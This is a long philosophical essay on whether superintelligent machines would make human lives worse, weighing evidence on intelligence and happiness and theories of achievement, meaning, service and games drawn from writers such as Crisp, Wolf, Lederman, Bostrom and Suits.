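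The philosopher Roger Crisp tests the value of higher pleasures with a story in *Mill on Utilitarianism* (1997). An angel offers a soul in heaven a choice between two lives on Earth. One is the life of the composer Joseph Haydn, who is successful, cheerful and well travelled, and dies at 77. The other is the life of an oyster, which feels only a faint pleasure, like that of floating very drunk in a warm bath. When the soul asks for Haydn's life, the angel offers to make the oyster's life as long as the soul likes.

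If pleasure simply adds up, the soul should accept at some point. Suppose that Haydn enjoys 100 units of pleasure a year and the oyster 0.01. The oyster's life of $T$ years contains more pleasure when

$$0.01 \times T > 100 \times 77,$$

which is true once $T$ exceeds 770,000 years. Most people would still choose Haydn. Mill can agree with them, because he thinks that no quantity of a lower pleasure equals a higher one, but then he has to explain why sensible people leave concerts early to have dinner. A hedonist who simply adds up pleasure can reply that nobody can imagine 770,000 years, or a pleasure that never becomes boring.

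People who choose Haydn's life over the oyster's may not be choosing it for his intelligence, since he also has friends, music and applause, which the oyster lacks. To test intelligence alone, the angel would have to offer two human lives that are equal in happiness, friendship and music but differ in intelligence. That choice is much harder, and tossing a coin would not seem a terrible mistake.

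### Measuring human excellence

Perfectionists, who value the exercise of central human capacities, have to say what counts as exercising them well. They could measure a person's reasoning against the best that humans can do, or place all minds on one absolute scale. Suppose an engineer reasons at level 80, the best human at 100, and a new machine at 10,000.

| Standard of excellence | Engineer before the machine | Engineer after it |
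|---|---|---|
| Share of the human best | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Absolute level | 80 | 80 |
| Share of the best known mind | 0.8 | 0.008 |

If excellence is relative to one's own kind, the machine doesn't affect human excellence. On an absolute scale, human lives were always modest, and the machine makes them no worse. The engineer's score falls only if perfectionists measure her against the best mind anyone knows of. By that standard, she could become a hundred times more excellent just by switching off the machine. The standard again measures rank rather than excellence, and nothing in Aristotle's argument supports it.

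The view that intelligence makes lives go well has two plausible versions, which measure intelligence either against the norm for the species or on an absolute scale. Jeff McMahan imagined a chimpanzee whom scientists gave the mind of a ten-year-old child and who later lost it through brain damage. The chimpanzee seems to have suffered a misfortune even though he is now normal for his species, which counts against the species standard. The absolute version avoids this problem, but it implies that even the most gifted human who ever lived exercised reason very little compared with what is possible. It also gives people a reason to welcome cleverer machines that could teach them, since an engineer whose score rose from 80 to 90 would have a better life, however far ahead the machine teaching her was.

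### Kant's doubts about reason

Sauchelli, in *Artificial Intelligence, Personal Ontology, and Existential Risks*, takes intelligence to involve at least the ability to achieve one's goals consistently by choosing suitable means. Most people want to be happy, so on this definition more intelligent people should usually be happier.

Immanuel Kant doubted that intelligence makes lives go well. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he argued that if nature had meant reason to make humans happy, it would have chosen badly, because instinct would have done so more reliably. He observed that people who devote a cultivated reason to enjoying life often end up less content, and that some come to hate reason and envy ordinary people who live closer to instinct. Since Kant assumed that nature gives every creature organs suited to their purposes, he concluded that reason's purpose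 must be to produce a good will rather than happiness.

Few biologists would now accept that assumption. Natural selection can favour an ability that helps its owners leave descendants, whether or not it makes them happy or good. But Kant's observation does not depend on his account of nature. A person can be very good at getting what she pursues and still choose her aims very badly. The philosopher Mark Walker makes a similar point in Gizmodo's *Is human super-intelligence a bad idea?*, where he denies that the intelligence measured by IQ tests is a tool for getting everything else one wants.

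### What surveys have found

Psychologists who test whether more intelligent people are happier measure intelligence mostly with IQ tests and happiness by asking people how they feel. Veenhoven and Choi (2012), in *Does Intelligence Boost Happiness?*, reviewed 23 studies of 15,827 people in ten countries and found no overall link. In one long follow-up of gifted American schoolchildren, those with IQs above 180 were no happier forty years later than those with IQs above 140. People who believed they were intelligent were considerably happier, but this may be because happy people think well of themselves.

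*The relationship between happiness and intelligent quotient* (Ali, Ambler and colleagues, 2012) found a link between higher IQ and greater happiness in a 2007 survey of 6,870 adults in England. Interviewers estimated IQ by asking people to read 50 words aloud. Compared with people whose IQ was between 120 and 129, those between 70 and 79 had 43% higher odds of giving a less happy answer (95% confidence interval 13% to 82%). The average difference was small. People who called themselves very happy had a mean IQ of 103.3, compared with 100.2 for those who were "not too happy", on a scale with a standard deviation of 17.

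Most of the link seems to come from people's circumstances. Adjusting for income reduced the statistical effect of IQ by 58%, and adjusting for whether people needed help with everyday tasks reduced it by 63%. After the researchers adjusted for all the main factors, including health and marital status, the group with the lowest IQs was happier than the group with the highest, with 27% lower odds of a less happy answer. That last result only just reached statistical significance. It is also hard to interpret, because the researchers adjusted for symptoms of anxiety and depression, which removes part of the unhappiness they wanted to explain.

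These figures support the claim that intelligence is useful for gaining other goods, but not the idea that it makes people happy directly. *Three models for the regulation of polygenic scores in reproduction*, which discusses whether parents should be free to select embryos by predicted IQ, adds that a society could weaken the link between intelligence and happiness by making income, health and independence depend less on intelligence.

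Larger and newer studies mostly find weak links or none. *Smarter people are happier, says new analysis involving 80,000 participants* (Jarrett, 2017) describes a meta-analysis in which 33 papers with nearly 50,000 participants showed a weak correlation between intelligence and life satisfaction that was not statistically significant. More intelligent people were somewhat more satisfied with their jobs, but among people with equally complex and well-paid jobs, they were less satisfied, perhaps because they were bored. *Is IQ related to happiness and life satisfaction?* (Erceg, Greenberg and Cobeta, 2024) found a correlation of −0.04 between IQ and momentary happiness among 3,688 people, which means that differences in IQ account for less than 0.2% of the differences in happiness.

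All these researchers compared people who differ in many ways besides intelligence. Armitage, Wootton and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of intelligence with Mendelian randomization in *An exploration into the causal relationships between educational attainment, intelligence, and wellbeing* (2024). Parents pass on their genetic variants more or less at random, so people who inherit variants linked to higher intelligence resemble the treatment group in an experiment. An additional standard deviation of intelligence changed wellbeing by −0.004 (95% confidence interval −0.028 to 0.017), which is practically nothing. When the researchers held schooling constant, the effect became slightly negative, at −0.044. When they held intelligence constant, 3.6 extra years of schooling raised wellbeing by 0.103. Their genetic predictors were weak at separating intelligence from schooling, so the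 negative figure is much less secure than the finding of no overall effect.

Averages could still hide important benefits. Dolan (2026), in *Is intelligence related to happiness?*, reports a study of more than 270,000 Norwegian conscripts. Men with higher cognitive ability later had a lower risk of nearly every mental disorder examined, except bipolar disorder. Dolan also reports that members of Mensa, a society for people with very high IQs, had lower wellbeing than a control group. But people who join Mensa may be unusual in other ways, and a German study of gifted adults found no general difference. The review *Non-Cognitive Specificities of Intellectually Gifted Children and Adolescents* reports an average difference in life satisfaction of −0.01 standard deviations between gifted young people and the rest.

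The surveys do not support Kant's stronger suggestion that cultivated reason makes people miserable, but they also give people of ordinary intelligence little reason to envy the very clever. They cannot show how much humans benefit from being able to reason at all, because nearly everyone surveyed can speak, plan and count, and people also benefit from the reasoning of others. A patient with an IQ of 85, for example, gets the same antibiotics as one with an IQ of 125.

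### Cognition and the capacity for welfare

Comparisons between species cover a much wider range of minds. They also raise the different question of whether a cleverer animal has more wellbeing to gain or lose. A human can look forward to a wedding for months, remember it for decades and grieve for a marriage that ended. A hen probably cannot do any of these. On one view, higher cognition adds new kinds of pleasure and pain to those that simpler animals have.

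Intelligence may also reduce suffering. Peter Singer pointed out that captors can tell a human prisoner that they will release him unharmed when the war ends, but nobody can explain to a captured wild animal that it is safe, so it may be as terrified as if it were about to die. Richard Dawkins has suggested that a less intelligent animal might need stronger pain to learn what to avoid. These arguments show that more intelligence need not mean more intense pain or pleasure, though they don't settle how intense an animal's feelings are.

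In 2023 Rethink Priorities published estimates of animals' welfare ranges, meaning the difference between the best and worst an animal can feel at one time. With the human range set at 1, the median estimate was about 0.5 for pigs and 0.3 for chickens. The estimates were very uncertain, with a 90% interval for pigs of 0.005 to just over 1. The researchers assumed hedonism and scored animals on dozens of traits. Because some of those traits were cognitive, the estimates are not independent evidence that cognition widens the range.

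A wider range of possible welfare also doesn't guarantee a better life. If a pig's welfare can range from −0.25 to 0.25 and a human's from −0.5 to 0.5, a pig at 0.2 is doing better than a human at −0.4. Mill likewise conceded that a being with higher faculties needs more to make him happy and can probably suffer more acutely. In *Capacity for Welfare across Species* (2022), the philosopher Tatjana Višak goes further and argues that animals with simpler minds can be as well off as humans. If she is wrong and cognition does widen the range, a conscious superintelligence might be capable of far greater happiness than any human, but that capacity would not reduce human happiness.

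### Being smarter than the neighbours

Veenhoven and Choi found no link between IQ and happiness among individuals, but across 143 nations the correlation between average IQ and average happiness was 0.60. They summarised their conclusion in their subtitle, "Smartness of all pays more that being smarter than others". They think that people benefit from having intelligent compatriots, because modern economies, hospitals and courts need many people with abstract skills to run them. Their conclusion is the opposite of what Hirsch's idea of a positional good suggests, which is that people might benefit from being cleverer than others even if intelligence brought them nothing else.

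The evidence for this is much weaker than a correlation of 0.60 suggests. The correlation fell to 0.35 when the researchers adjusted for buying power, and was only 0.17 among rich nations. Averaging across a whole country also removes most of the personal differences that obscure a correlation among individuals, so the national and individual figures are not directly comparable. The IQ data are worse still, because they come from a 2006 collection by Richard Lynn and Tatu Vanhanen, who had test results for only 113 of their 192 countries and estimated the others from neighbouring countries. Critics found that the score of 59 for Equatorial Guinea came from children in a Spanish home for the developmentally disabled.

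*Relative Verbal Intelligence and Happiness* (Nikolaev and McGee, 2016) presents the best evidence that being ahead of others matters. It compares the scores of 25,257 Americans on a ten-word vocabulary test with those of people of the same age group, sex and state. People who scored above their peers were happier. After accounting for this relative score, the absolute score no longer made a significant difference. The paper's model predicts that more than 40% of people at the top of their peer group would call themselves very happy, compared with 24% at the bottom.

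That gap is larger than anything that could happen. Let $a$ be a person's own score and $m$ the average score of her peers. In the simplest version of the model, the part of the prediction that depends on vocabulary is

$$-0.029a + 0.065(a - m) = 0.036a - 0.065m.$$

Nikolaev and McGee get the increase from 24% to 40% in the share of very happy people by holding a person's own score at the average of 6 and moving her from six words below her peers to six words above them. Her peers would have to average 12 words on a ten-word test in the first case, and none in the second. In the data, the averages of different peer groups have a standard deviation of only about 0.7 words, and a difference of that size would change the share of very happy people by roughly one percentage point. Because the result depends on differences between groups, it could also reflect anything else that varies between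 them, such as house prices. Nikolaev and McGee warn against reading it as cause and effect.

Neither study compared people with machines, and a machine isolated from people would not compete with them for jobs or husbands. If Veenhoven and Choi are right that intelligent compatriots make everyone around them happier, people might even benefit from living near superior minds. But this benefit depends on shared hospitals and courts, and on laws that protect people who do badly in tests. Gorillas also live near a more intelligent species, which has cut down much of their forest. The people who scored lowest in the surveys had rights and votes, so the surveys cannot show how an intelligence gap between species would affect the less intelligent one.

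### Power over circumstances

Human intelligence has demonstrably given people power over their circumstances. In 1800 about four in ten children died before their fifth birthday, and now about one in twenty-five does. Humans are also the only species that has deliberately rid itself of a disease. Smallpox killed hundreds of millions of people in the twentieth century before health workers eradicated it with a vaccine.

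Human brains had reached roughly their present size by 100,000 years ago, but for nearly all the time since, parents could do little to stop their children dying of infections. People needed writing, trade, laboratories and a very large population before they could use their intelligence to prevent these deaths. Most of what protects a person is the work of others, which may be one reason her own IQ predicts her happiness so poorly.

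Having power over circumstances is also different from having a good life. A small child with little such power can have a wonderful summer. Power lets people bring about more of what they choose, but they can choose badly or harm others. Governments built the hydrogen bomb using the same knowledge that doctors used to develop radiotherapy. Farming let people control their food supply, yet skeletons from several regions show that early farmers were shorter and less healthy than the foragers before them.

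Some of this power never depended on cognitive primacy. A smallpox vaccine works by its effect on the immune system, and it would work just as well if a more intelligent species existed. But humans have depended on being more intelligent in their dealings with other animals, such as the wolves they hunted to extinction in Britain, which could not work out what a trap was for. Humans have not yet had to deal with a rival that could set traps they would not recognize.

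## Achievement and being needed

People value their intelligence partly for what it lets them do for others. The health workers who eradicated smallpox spared millions of strangers from the disease, and many of them probably considered it the best thing they ever did. Machines could threaten this good in two ways. They could surpass people by becoming able to do such work better, or make people redundant by actually doing it, so that nobody needs a human to. A village doctor could be surpassed and still keep her patients, and machines can make people redundant without being intelligent, as looms did to the handloom weavers.

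### What makes a life meaningful

Philosophers who write about meaning in life usually mean a way for a life to be good that is distinct from happiness and morality. Wolf (2007), in *Meaning in Life and Why It Matters*, gives the example of staying up all night to sew her daughter a butterfly costume. She loses sleep, so she isn't doing it for her own good, and no duty requires her to get the angle of the wings right. She does it out of love, and she thinks people can love philosophy, the cello or a garden in a similar way.

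Her theory is that meaning arises when someone loves something worthy of love and engages with it in a positive way. Happily doing crossword puzzles all day does not make a person's life meaningful, because the puzzles are not worth that much devotion. People must also create, protect, honour or otherwise actively affirm what they love, rather than only admire it from a distance. In the 2010 book of the same title, she says that a person must be "able to do something about it or with it".

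Wolf combines two views that other philosophers hold separately. Subjectivists think a life is meaningful to the extent that a person cares about things, or reaches the goals she ranks highest. *The Meaning of Life*, Thaddeus Metz's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives a standard objection that, on this view, a man could make his life meaningful by keeping exactly 3,732 hairs on his head. Objectivists reply that some activities are worth doing in themselves and others are not. Metz, an objectivist, thinks people's lives gain meaning when they use their reason in exceptional ways, as Einstein and Mandela did. He allows that Mother Teresa's life could have been somewhat meaningful even if her charity work had bored her.

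None of these theories explicitly requires a person to be the best or the first. On the subjectivist view, rank matters only to people who care about it. A violinist whose only goal is to be the best player alive loses something when a machine plays better, but a violinist who wants to play Bach well does not. Mandela's life would look no less exceptional beside a machine that reasoned faster than he did, even though Metz's word "exceptional" might seem to imply rank.

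Some theories do make meaning depend on being needed. Peter Singer and other objectivists think that meaning comes from good consequences. In the simplest version of this idea, what counts is the difference a person makes:

$$D = V(\text{with her action}) - V(\text{without it}),$$

where $V$ is the value of what happens. If a doctor cures 100 patients a year and a colleague would otherwise have cured 90 of them, her difference is 10 cures. If a machine would have cured all 100, it is zero. But few workers are irreplaceable even now, and most people would say that the doctor did something worthwhile for every patient she cured. The simplest version therefore seems too demanding.

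### Penicillin and the alien

Rank seems to matter most in discovery, because only one person can be first. The philosopher Harvey Lederman discusses this in *ChatGPT and the Meaning of Life*, a 2025 essay that the University of Texas republished in part in 2026. He recalls Robert Falcon Scott, who reached the South Pole in January 1912 and found the flag that Roald Amundsen had planted there a month earlier. Scott was devastated to have arrived "without the reward of priority". Lederman worries that ideas could run out as unexplored places did. His pessimist argues as follows:

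1. Making a discovery is good for its own sake.
2. Nobody can be the first to discover something twice, and machines may take all the worthwhile discoveries that remain.
3. So humans could lose something good that they can never get back.

Lederman grew up believing the first premise but now rejects it. If we learned that an alien had discovered penicillin thousands of years before Alexander Fleming, we would not think Fleming's life had gone worse, because his work relieved a great deal of human suffering and the alien's did not. Lederman concludes that discoveries matter for what they bring about, including the lives saved and the discoverer's joy and understanding.

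Our regard for Fleming does not seem to depend even on his having been the first human to discover penicillin. Ernest Duchesne, a French medical student, came close to anticipating him in 1897. His thesis described how a mould related to Fleming's could protect guinea pigs from lethal bacteria, but hardly anyone noticed. Few people who learn about Duchesne think any less of Fleming's life. Howard Florey and Ernst Chain, the Oxford scientists who turned penicillin into a usable medicine, were not the first to discover it either, but they shared the 1945 Nobel Prize with Fleming.

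Patients still had to wait for Fleming in the cases of the alien and Duchesne, but they would not have had to wait if a machine had already published the results. Two more cases illustrate this difference.

| What happened | Was Fleming first? | Did he work it out himself? | Did patients depend on him? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody found penicillin before him | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An alien found it and told nobody | No | Yes | Yes |
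| A machine published it a week earlier, but he hadn't heard | No | Yes | No |
| He read the machine's paper and copied the method | No | No | No |

The alien changes only whether Fleming was first, so the case is a good test, and Lederman seems right about the result. Fleming's life does seem to have gone less well in the third case, but only because patients no longer depended on him. The same would be true if a rival in Paris had published a week earlier. Fleming is redundant either way, and it makes no difference whether whoever got there first was more intelligent than he was.

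### Difficulty and competence

The third case also leaves Fleming with an achievement. Bradford (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, defines an achievement as a difficult process that a person carries out competently and that ends in a product. Tying shoelaces is not an achievement for most people, but it is for a man with one arm. Reaching the top of Everest by helicopter is too easy to be an achievement. The product can be worthless in itself, as when a runner ends up on the far side of a finish line. An achievement can involve luck as long as the person's competence earns her the credit, and Bradford counts the development of penicillin as an example.

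She explains the value of achievement with a form of perfectionism that counts both reason and the will among the central human capacities. Difficult tasks exercise the will, and doing them competently exercises reason. On this account, the Fleming who has not heard about the machine's paper achieves as much as the real one and loses only the extra value that a life-saving product adds.

A task also doesn't become easier for a person when a machine can do it easily. Lederman describes the Victorian mathematician William Shanks, who calculated π by hand to 707 digits, nearly 200 of them wrong because of a mistake. Shanks later spent years on a table of the reciprocals of prime numbers, which a machine could have produced in a day by the 1940s. Lederman finds this sad, but on Bradford's account the machine does not diminish Shanks's achievement, because he still had to do all the work himself.

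Being first can still matter indirectly. Bradford counts the first ascent of Everest as a great achievement, and her theory can explain why it was greater than most later ascents. Edmund Hillary and Tenzing Norgay did not know whether anyone could climb the final ridge, while everyone who followed them knew it was possible. Similarly, once a machine has proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a mathematician looking for her own proof knows that it is true, so she no longer risks wasting her career trying to prove something false. She can refuse to read the machine's proof, but she would find it hard to avoid hearing that it exists. So just knowing what machines have found could make some human achievements smaller.

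Difficulty may matter less to achievement than Bradford thinks. *Automation, work and the achievement gap* (Danaher and Nyholm, 2020) argues that great effort often accompanies achievement but isn't necessary for it. In its example, if Mozart wrote an opera with less effort than a lesser composer would have needed, it would be odd to say that he achieved less.

### The achievement gap

Danaher and Nyholm worry more about machines than Bradford's theory suggests they should. They think the value of an achievement depends on how valuable the result is, how far the person brought it about by more than luck, how much effort, time or stress it involved, and whether she acted voluntarily. They argue that automation at work tends to reduce the first three. When an algorithm plans a worker's route through an Amazon warehouse, she no longer has to think about it, and less of the result is her doing.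 A technician who maintains the machines is like a member of a band's road crew, who is necessary to the concert but does not play in it. Even AlphaGo's programmers did not work out its winning moves.

They call this loss an achievement gap, in which something good happens but no human deserves much praise for it. It mirrors what other philosophers call a responsibility gap, in which a machine does harm and there is nobody to blame.

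Their paper opens with Lee Sedol's retirement from Go, but their four conditions do not explain what he lost. They consider his titles neither good nor bad for the world, so AlphaGo could not have made the results less valuable. It did not play his games against other professionals, reduce the years of training behind them or force him to play. Lee lost first place, and subjectivists can explain that loss by how much he cared about it. The warehouse worker's loss is different, because achievement gaps come from handing tasks over to machines, however intelligent the machines are. The software that plans her route may be useless for anything else, and a more intelligent machine would not change her job unless someone installed it in her warehouse.

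The size of the gap is also uncertain, because machines can make new achievements possible while taking over old ones. Someone who cannot write code may now be able to build a program she has imagined for years. Danaher and Nyholm propose several ways to limit the damage. Employers could give displaced workers more autonomy, or let them carve their own designs on machine-made furniture. Workers could take pride in what a team of people and machines produces, though this may mean little to someone whose part has shrunk. People could also look for achievement outside work, in sport, art or family life, but Danaher and Nyholm admit that machines could create achievement gaps there too.

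### Meeting other people's needs

Work can also be valuable because other people need it. Lederman calls work that meets others' significant needs and wants "service", and he thinks it is good in itself in a way that discovery is not. A nurse who relieves a patient's pain makes her own life go better as well as the patient's. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), a factory manager promises that his robots will free everyone from labour, and his engineer objects that "there was something good in service".

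Lederman thinks everyone should agree that the end of needed work would be a loss of some kind. The pessimists he argues against also say that humanity would be worse off overall and that nothing could make up for the loss. Karl Marx gave one argument for this in his notebooks of 1844. He thought that people fully realize their human nature by producing what others need, so they could never do so without needed work.

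Lederman replies that pessimists forget how bad most jobs are. In 2021 Luo Huazhang, a former factory worker in Sichuan, wrote a popular post praising "lying flat", by which he meant doing as he pleased and reading philosophy. Many overworked young Chinese agreed with him. Lederman also suspects that professionals like himself have mistaken the way they were brought up for a basic truth about human life. His strongest reply is that there is something narcissistic about regretting the end of other people's suffering because you lose the chance to be a hero.

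This is a good answer to anyone who would keep malaria to give doctors something to do. It is a weaker answer to someone who says only that the doctors would lose something, since a retired firefighter can be glad that there are fewer fires and still miss putting them out. Lederman accepts this, and compares the loss to the disappearance of the dialects of Val Camonica, an Alpine valley, which have separate words for chestnuts that are boiled, dried or made into porridge. The old people there do not want to return to a time when they couldn't be sure of a meal, but he thinks they can reasonably grieve for what has gone.

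Whether the end of need would involve any loss depends on whether service is good only when somebody needs help. Courage in battle is good, but a country at peace does not seem worse in any respect for having no battles. If service is similar, nothing is lost when nobody needs help, and Lederman has conceded too much to the pessimists. If service is good for its own sake whatever the circumstances, a world without need does lack something, but there is also a reason, however weak, to leave a few needs unmet so that people can serve, which is uncomfortably close to the attitude he calls narcissistic.

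Pessimists can still fairly reply that vaccinators had other diseases to turn to when smallpox disappeared, so past successes tell us little about what would happen if people ran out of needs altogether. But a machine that nurses better than any human would not by itself make human nurses unnecessary. If there were too few such machines, or patients couldn't reach them, patients would need human nurses as much as before. Cheap machines slightly worse than the best nurses could do far more to make nurses redundant.

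### A robot that is a better parent

People could insist on serving others even if machines were available, but those they served might be worse off. Lederman reports an example from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which a robot could teach your child to read better than you can and, unlike you, would never snap at the child. Bostrom suggests that it would be selfish to get in the robot's way, and that parents who love their children might give up raising them.

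Wolf's example of staying up all night to sew her daughter a butterfly costume shows why this argument is hard to dismiss. She sews for her daughter's sake, so if a machine could make a better costume, her love seems to give her a reason to let it. But her daughter may want a costume her mother made, which a machine can't supply.

Lederman finds Bostrom's question hard. He points out that much of caring for someone is meeting small needs, and that the value of helping each other could outweigh a robot's greater skill. If a father takes ten seconds longer than a robot to tie his son's shoelaces, the boy loses very little.

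Even now, parents are hardly ever the best people available to raise their children. Some neighbour is usually more patient, but nobody thinks he should raise them instead. A child who already loves her mother needs that particular person, so a mother need not be redundant just because others are better at parenting. Bostrom could reply that the robot would live with the family from the child's birth, before she had become attached to anyone. His argument is stronger in that case, but her parents could still ask why she should not become attached to them instead, if they would do the job well enough.

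### A world that needs nothing from anyone

Bostrom (2024), in *Deep Utopia*, imagines a "post-instrumental" condition, in which human effort is not needed for any practical purpose. Hammerton (2024), reviewing the book, explains that Bostrom distinguishes shallow from deep redundancy. In shallow redundancy, machines do nearly all paid work, but people still have to exercise to get fit and study to learn French. Bostrom thinks they could live well by developing a leisure culture of hobbies, art, sport and conversation. In deep redundancy, tiny robots condition people's muscles while they sleep, and machines put knowledge of French directly into their brains.

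Superintelligence alone would not create either condition. The machines would also have to work for people, and people would have to accept their help. If machines on the Moon could cure every disease but never did, people would still need doctors.

Bostrom suggests several ways for people to find purpose in deep redundancy. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* arranges them by how strict a person is about what counts as cheating. Someone who objects only to artificially stimulated bliss could read great books or contemplate scientific truths that others have discovered. If she wants a real chance of failing, she could play sports or climb Everest. If she wants to make a difference to somebody, a friend could pledge to be sad unless she reaches the summit. If she wants a purpose that nobody has invented for her benefit, she could take part in religious rituals or honour her grandmother's wish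 to be remembered by her descendants.

The reviewer finds the friend's pledge gimmicky. A need can be real even if someone chose to have it, as when a guest skips lunch to enjoy dinner more. But the friend could end her sadness by dropping the pledge, so the climber is saving her from something she is doing to herself. The reviewer mentions the more natural case of athletes who play for a community that cares about the result. Their supporters are really disappointed when they lose, and didn't take on that disappointment to give the players something to do.

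A machine could not fulfil the grandmother's wish at all. She wanted her own descendants to remember her, just as Wolf's daughter might want a costume from her mother. Lederman adds the example of forming one's own character, which he thinks no machine can do for a person. A more intelligent machine would not make people redundant in these cases, because they require particular people rather than the best performance.

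Bostrom accepts that life in his utopia would lack part of what Metz's theory requires, because completely redundant people cannot produce anything of value. He replies that they could still love and appreciate what is good, and develops a theory of meaning on which this can be enough. Wolf would probably disagree, since she thinks that passive appreciation falls short of meaning, though she might accept that people have meaningful lives if they perform the plays they love as well as watch them. Hammerton objects that Bostrom offers one plausible theory that gives the result he wants but does not systematically defend it against its rivals.

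Bostrom also suggests that intense pleasure and beauty could make up for a lack of meaning. Hammerton replies that we can't tell whether they would until we know how to weigh these goods against meaning. Suppose a person moving to utopia gains 50 units of pleasure and loses 20 units of meaning. She is better off overall if a unit of meaning is worth two units of pleasure, but worse off if it is worth three. Lederman says that love, friendship and new works of art would more than compensate for the loss of work, but he faces the same difficulty because he does not explain how he compared them.

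### A life of games

The philosopher Bernard Suits proposed in *The Grasshopper* (1978) that people whose needs were all met would spend their lives playing games. He defined playing a game as a voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles. In his full definition, the player pursues a goal that can be described without mentioning the game, the rules forbid the most efficient ways of reaching it, and the player accepts the rules because they make the activity possible. A golfer, for example, wants to get a ball into a hole, and she accepts that she can't carry it there because otherwise she would not be playing golf.

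Lederman prefers to call such activities "artificial projects" and counts Amundsen's and Scott's journeys to the Pole among them. That seems wrong for 1911, because there was no easier way to get there. Scott had brought motor sledges to save effort and gave them up only when they failed. But the tourists who now fly to within one degree of the Pole and ski the last 111 kilometres are playing a game in Suits's sense, since the plane could have taken them further. Mathematics could change in the same way. If machines have published every proof a human could find, a person who works one out for herself is choosing an unnecessary obstacle. Her work is still as necessary as before if machines can prove the theorems but no one has access to the proofs.

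In *Automation and Utopia* (2019), Danaher welcomes such a future. Lederman quotes his claim that "Work is bad for most people most of the time", and reports that Danaher wants to hasten the end of human work and follows Suits in looking to games for purpose. Games also largely meet the conditions for achievement that Danaher later set out with Nyholm. A chess player causes her own victory and may train for years to achieve it, and she plays more freely than most people work because she does not need wages from it. Her victory does not benefit anyone, but Danaher and Nyholm accept that something can be an achievement without doing so.

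Bradford's theory also supports the value of games. She points out that people bake bread and brew beer at home even when they could easily buy better, which suggests that they find difficulty worthwhile for its own sake. One drawback is that her theory also counts washing all your clothes by hand on a washboard as an achievement. She answers that people have more valuable achievements to pursue, such as careers and raising a family. Her answer is weaker in Bostrom's utopia, which might contain neither, though learning the violin would presumably still be a better use of time there than washing clothes by hand.

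On Wolf's view, a life of games could be as meaningless as a life of crossword puzzles if the games are not worth loving. Being unnecessary does not count against a game. Nobody needs an amateur to play the cello, yet Wolf treats practising it as something a person can do out of love for the music. Suits himself doubted utopia for a different reason. At the end of his book, the Grasshopper, who has argued for a life of games, has a vision in which people realize that everything they do is a game and conclude that their lives are not worth living.

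### When help is one request away

A common worry about that vision is that chosen obstacles could come to feel pointless if a machine would remove them on request. Danaher and Nyholm say that people cannot earn more praise by making a task arbitrarily harder. A clerk who could use his hands does not deserve extra credit for typing with his nose. But a golfer's obstacles are not arbitrary in the same way, because without them there would be no golf. People also already choose to do hard things when easier ways exist. Climbers don't feel foolish just because helicopters exist, and chess players carry phones that could choose every move for them.

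Danger is harder to preserve than difficulty. A climber who can summon a rescue at any moment is not risking her life, and some climbers may think an ascent without risk doesn't count. Bostrom briefly mentions zones where the machines would not help anyone, and Astral Codex Ten asks what should happen if a climber in one of them falls into a crevasse and begs for rescue. Saving her would mean the danger was never real, but refusing would mean letting her die for the sake of a hobby after she has changed her mind.

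Greater knowledge could also spoil a game even if nobody became redundant. The review describes a hypothetical computer that could predict from a weightlifter's genes and training exactly how much she would ever lift. A competition would then show little except who had missed the fewest training sessions. This problem would come from machines surpassing people, because the computer would understand the sport better than any coach. It would arise only if people heard the predictions, and it would affect some sports more than others. A forecast that gives one baseball team a 78.6% chance of winning still leaves a reason to watch, and bookmakers publish something similar today.

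Astral Codex Ten suggests that politics might be another source of purpose, since people would still have to decide whether to allow zones without rescue, and under what conditions. The decision would matter to others and would not be a game. But people would need the power to make it and enough understanding of the consequences to make it well.

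## Understanding the world and mattering in it

Even if people kept their work and freedom, they could stop understanding the world once machines overtook them. They could also matter less in the universe as a whole if the machines' lives had value of their own.

### Hofstadter's cockroaches

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), long believed that machines were hundreds of years away from anything like a human mind, but by 2023 he had changed his view. In an interview transcribed in *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI*, he says that he thinks about AI almost all the time and that it depresses him. He expects machines to become "as incomprehensible to us as we are to cockroaches", even if they do not destroy humanity. He made a similar comparison, to both cockroaches and fleas, in Quartz's *Q&A*.

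Hofstadter is upset about several things. Beliefs about the mind that he held for decades have collapsed. He also feels "extremely inferior" to systems that know far more and think far faster than he does, which is a complaint about rank. And he says that being eclipsed might be all right if it took hundreds of years. A slower change would give people time to adjust, but the machines would end up just as incomprehensible, so incomprehension probably explains only part of his distress.

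His comparison also leaves out the important fact that humans, unlike cockroaches, can ask questions. No teacher could explain a kitchen to a cockroach, but a superintelligence would presumably teach humans better than any human could. The physicist David Deutsch argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that people can in principle understand anything that anyone can explain. In practice they may run out of time. Someone who read one line of the Riemann proof every ten seconds, eight hours a day and 250 days a year, would need about 24 years to finish reading it, without necessarily understanding it.

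Lederman, who quotes Hofstadter's remark, describes what a minor contributor might lose. He says that his philosophical work lies in "a little backwater of human thought" and that he can't follow every detail of what leading thinkers do. But he understands enough to feel part of a joint human effort to advance knowledge, create art and improve the world. If machines did this work in ways as alien to him as human work is to a cockroach, he would no longer feel part of it.

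Lederman already places himself well below the leading researchers, so this worry isn't about rank. The loss he fears is like that of a football supporter who keeps her seat but can no longer follow the game. Whether he would suffer it depends on whose effort he wants to belong to. If machines on the Moon pursue their own physics, human physicists can carry on with theirs, and a minor contributor can still contribute. Lederman would lose his place if people gave up their own research because the machines' was better, or if he cared about the search for truth no matter who conducted it.

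### Crumbs from the table

"Catching crumbs from the table", a science fiction story by Ted Chiang in *Nature* (2000), imagines what human scientists might do in that position. It is written as a journal editorial, 25 years after anyone last submitted original research. The superior minds are "metahumans", people made more intelligent by gene therapy before birth. They share their findings by digital neural transfer, which ordinary brains cannot use, and the translations puzzle even the most brilliant humans.

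Some human scientists in the story leave the field, and others turn to interpretation. They decipher old metahuman papers and take metahuman devices apart to learn the physical principles behind them. They also study a mysterious collider under the Gobi Desert using neutrino detectors, which are themselves metahuman devices they don't understand. Critics call all this a waste of time, like Native Americans researching how to smelt bronze when they could get steel tools from Europe. The editor replies that humans are not competing with metahumans, because the economy provides abundance for everyone. He adds that interpretation still increases human knowledge, and that humans may spot applications metahumans would never think to look for.

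The editor sounds as if he is trying to cheer himself up, but his point about human knowledge is good. Scientists have always studied things that nobody designed for them to understand. A physiologist who works out what the liver does is also studying something she did not make, and her understanding is no worse for that. In Chiang's story, someone else already knows the answers, but the human scientists lose only the chance to discover them first.

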